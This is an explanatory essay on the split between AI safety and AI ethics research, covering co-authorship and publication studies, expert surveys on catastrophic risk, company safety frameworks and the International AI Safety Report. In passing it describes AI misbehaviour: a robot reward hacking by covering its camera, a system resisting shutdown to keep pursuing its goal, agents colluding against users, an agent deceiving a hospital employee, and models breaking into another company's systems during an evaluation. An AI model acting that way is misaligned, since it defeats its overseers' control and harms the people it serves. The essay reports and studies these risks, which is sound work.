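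- **Negative side effects:** the robot fetches a cup but knocks over a vase on the way.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** the owner has time to check only a few of the robot's actions.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot has to try new actions to learn, but some of them could start a fire.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned in one kitchen and has to work in a different one.

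AI ethics is mainly about the harm existing systems do and who suffers it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They found that the programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The two main conferences on AI ethics began the same year. Safety researchers had no comparable conference and published much of their work on blogs and laboratory websites.

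Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a complaint from each side. Some ethics researchers think attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to tell them what to build.

### How far apart are they?

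To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people, and they analysed collaboration for the 4,564 who had written at least two.

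Within this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the camps. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people and is therefore fragile.

The figure of 83.1% is harder to interpret than it looks. Authors count as "mixed" if their papers contain both kinds of term, and 51% of the 4,564 were mixed. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't share a paper, because it would make at least one of them mixed, so the calculation seems to depend on assigning mixed authors to one camp or the other. Some may count as mixed only because of their vocabulary, since a paper that mentions "AI transparency" matches terms on both lists. But the high proportion of mixed authors suggests that many people know at least a little about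 both subjects.

The evidence for fragility is weaker. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whichever camp they belong to. Distances between the camps were also not much greater than distances within them. A chain of five collaborations or fewer connected 23.6% of pairs within safety, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

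Researchers can also learn from the work of people they never write with, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. About 95% of the papers scored low on both. Of the rest, 32 rejected the other field's approach, 72 combined concerns from both fields without discussing the other's arguments, and 59 tried to work on shared problems.

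The 95% figure is not alarming in itself, since a paper on unfair lending need not discuss machines that escape human control. The lack of contact matters more where work in one field affects the other. For example, methods for removing toxic language from a model's output can make the model treat marginalised groups worse. Yet none of the 59 papers on shared problems dealt with making models robust against attack, a common topic in safety.

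Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the AI safety and ethics communities to cooperate on particular problems, but they also give reasons for keeping them separate. Separation lets each pursue its own questions without compromise. The two often study different harms, though, and reducing one doesn't remove the other.

### How much research is about safety?

Estimates differ mainly because people disagree about what to count. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading research repositories. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, used a very broad definition for ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* and compared safety with AI research of every kind. Three other counts cover leading conferences only: *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, *Brainrot* (2026), and a study by Silva and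 Oduro (2026), *Whose Safety?*

| Count | Papers covered | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine learning conferences | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in the first part of 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences on machine learning, language and ethics | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
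| *Brainrot* | The main machine learning and language conferences | About 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |

All four counts show rapid growth in the number of safety papers, but the counts depend on how safety is defined. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27.3% as safety. They classified most of the others as work on the reliability of ordinary systems or as general machine learning. The two teams agreed much more closely about ethics. Part of the gap that Roytburg and Miller found may therefore be between ethics and general machine learning.

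Safety research has specialisms of its own. In Silva and Oduro's count, 72% of safety papers were about three topics: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and training models to behave as people intend. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. These are among the dangers that companies and governments discuss most. However, the count leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

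The growth has come mostly from outside the original safety community. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* identified nine safety papers from 2019, five of them linked to organisations or funders dedicated to safety. For 2026 it identified 954, of which 150 had such links. Ordinary machine learning researchers now write most safety papers, so safety has become less separate from machine learning, but it remains distant from ethics.

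### Do sceptics know the arguments?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Yann LeCun put it at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Yudkowsky at almost 100%. LeCun and Hinton both became known for their work on neural networks, so a difference in subfield can't explain their disagreement.

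In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked into another explanation, that sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

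Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group expected advanced AI to behave like an agent that might resist control, and wanted to develop it more slowly.

Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from safety research.

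| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems that become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
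| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The idea is that even a harmless goal, such as fetching a cup, can give a robot a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the cup once it is off.

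Respondents who knew more about these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further and treats differences in exposure to the arguments as a partial cause of the disagreement.

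The survey doesn't establish that unfamiliarity with safety concepts leads people to dismiss catastrophic risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers or take a job in safety. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms from their work, and they disagreed very strongly with the statement about switching AI off.

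Field's survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on the cause. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts to read. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions changed little, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, and reading one short text is much less than knowing a literature. But if sceptics had merely lacked the arguments, reading a clear statement of them should have changed their opinions more.

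About half of respondents agreed that advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". Most (77%) also thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who were less familiar with such ideas tended to be more sceptical, and unfamiliarity may contribute a little to scepticism, but people also seem to disagree about what kind of thing a future AI will be.

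Specialisation limits what both groups know. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with some standard machine learning concepts. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares an AI researcher without safety training to a software developer who isn't a cybersecurity expert. The comparison is fair, but safety researchers can't yet demonstrate the catastrophe they fear most in the way a security expert can demonstrate a break-in.

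### One danger at a time

Companies that build the most capable models divide the subject in their own way. They publish safety frameworks that state what they will do if a model acquires a dangerous ability. Silva and Oduro note that most of these frameworks cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of human control.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as the company revised it in April 2025, set two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three domains.

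| Domain | What a model at the High threshold could do |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of serious software flaws |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would |

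A model that reached the High threshold needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical needed them during development. For each domain, testers chose tasks that represented steps toward severe harm and compared the results with the thresholds.

Companies report the results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It judged the same model to be below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement, so only the biology and chemistry judgement led to extra safeguards.

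### What falls between the tests

Critics object that real attacks span several domains. An AI agent used to break into a hospital's computers might persuade an employee to open a file, exploit a flaw in the hospital's software, and then avoid detection for weeks. A hacking test on a closed network has no employee to persuade, and persuasion was not one of OpenAI's three domains. The agent could fall short of every threshold and still succeed, because deceiving the employee might make up for mediocre hacking.

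AI systems that are each safe alone can also be dangerous together. Agents built from the same components may share a fault and fail at once, or they may learn to cooperate against their users' interests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this subject among the 163 that discussed or combined the concerns of safety and ethics.

Other harms appear only after release. Whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends partly on how employers use it, so a laboratory test can miss the problem. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 0.8% of safety papers drew on evidence from systems in use, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), new monitoring software makes it more practical to give outside researchers access to such systems, but access will probably also require legal protection from liability.

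Silva and Oduro are especially critical of the treatment of racial discrimination. Most frameworks have no threshold for it, however many people it affects. The two exceptions they mention are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract, partly because Silva and Oduro had defined safety in a way that put most work on social bias under ethics. But they also looked at the wording of 254 papers on race, whatever their classification, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

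The case for separate thresholds is that they make testing possible. A biologist can judge whether an answer would help a novice grow a virus, but probably can't judge an attack on a power company. If an AI company asked only whether a model was dangerous overall, nobody would know which test to run or which result should delay the release. Testing every combination of abilities would also be unrealistic, because ten abilities can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each combination could lead to harm in many ways.

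This is a good argument for having separate thresholds, but not for relying on them alone. Testers can't cover every combination, but they can choose a few realistic scenarios and test whether a model can complete them from start to finish, as DARPA did each year with its office assistant CALO. Companies can also watch for harm after release. Tests can cause harm too, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026.

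Separate safeguards can also interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a learning system both private and robust is harder than making it only one of the two. They want researchers to study systematically how safeguards from the two fields interact, and who is harmed when they conflict.

### Attempts at synthesis

Some researchers have tried to bring the specialisms together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for people from both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller welcome the association but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like reviewers from both fields to judge papers together. They also propose shared benchmarks that would require a model to resist attempts to get round its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

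The largest attempt is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report contains. The 2026 edition lists 93 contributors, including Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, also contributed, as did Kasirzadeh.

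Such a group couldn't agree on a single probability of catastrophe, and the report doesn't give one, though it occasionally includes numerical forecasts, such as those from the pilot study on the pace of progress. Where experts disagree, it describes their positions and the gaps in the evidence. This lets people with opposed views work on one document. The disadvantage is that a minister can learn that experts disagree about loss of control without learning which side has the better case. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

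It covers a wider range of dangers than most company frameworks, under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs. Roytburg and Miller criticised the 2025 edition for largely neglecting bias and fairness, which was somewhat harsh because it had a section on bias. The criticism applies better to the 2026 edition, which concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and no longer has separate sections on bias, privacy or copyright.

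The 2026 edition also discusses most dangers separately, which makes it easier for specialists to write and check. It covers manipulation and cyberattacks in different sections, so a reader interested in an agent that could do both has to combine the two sections.
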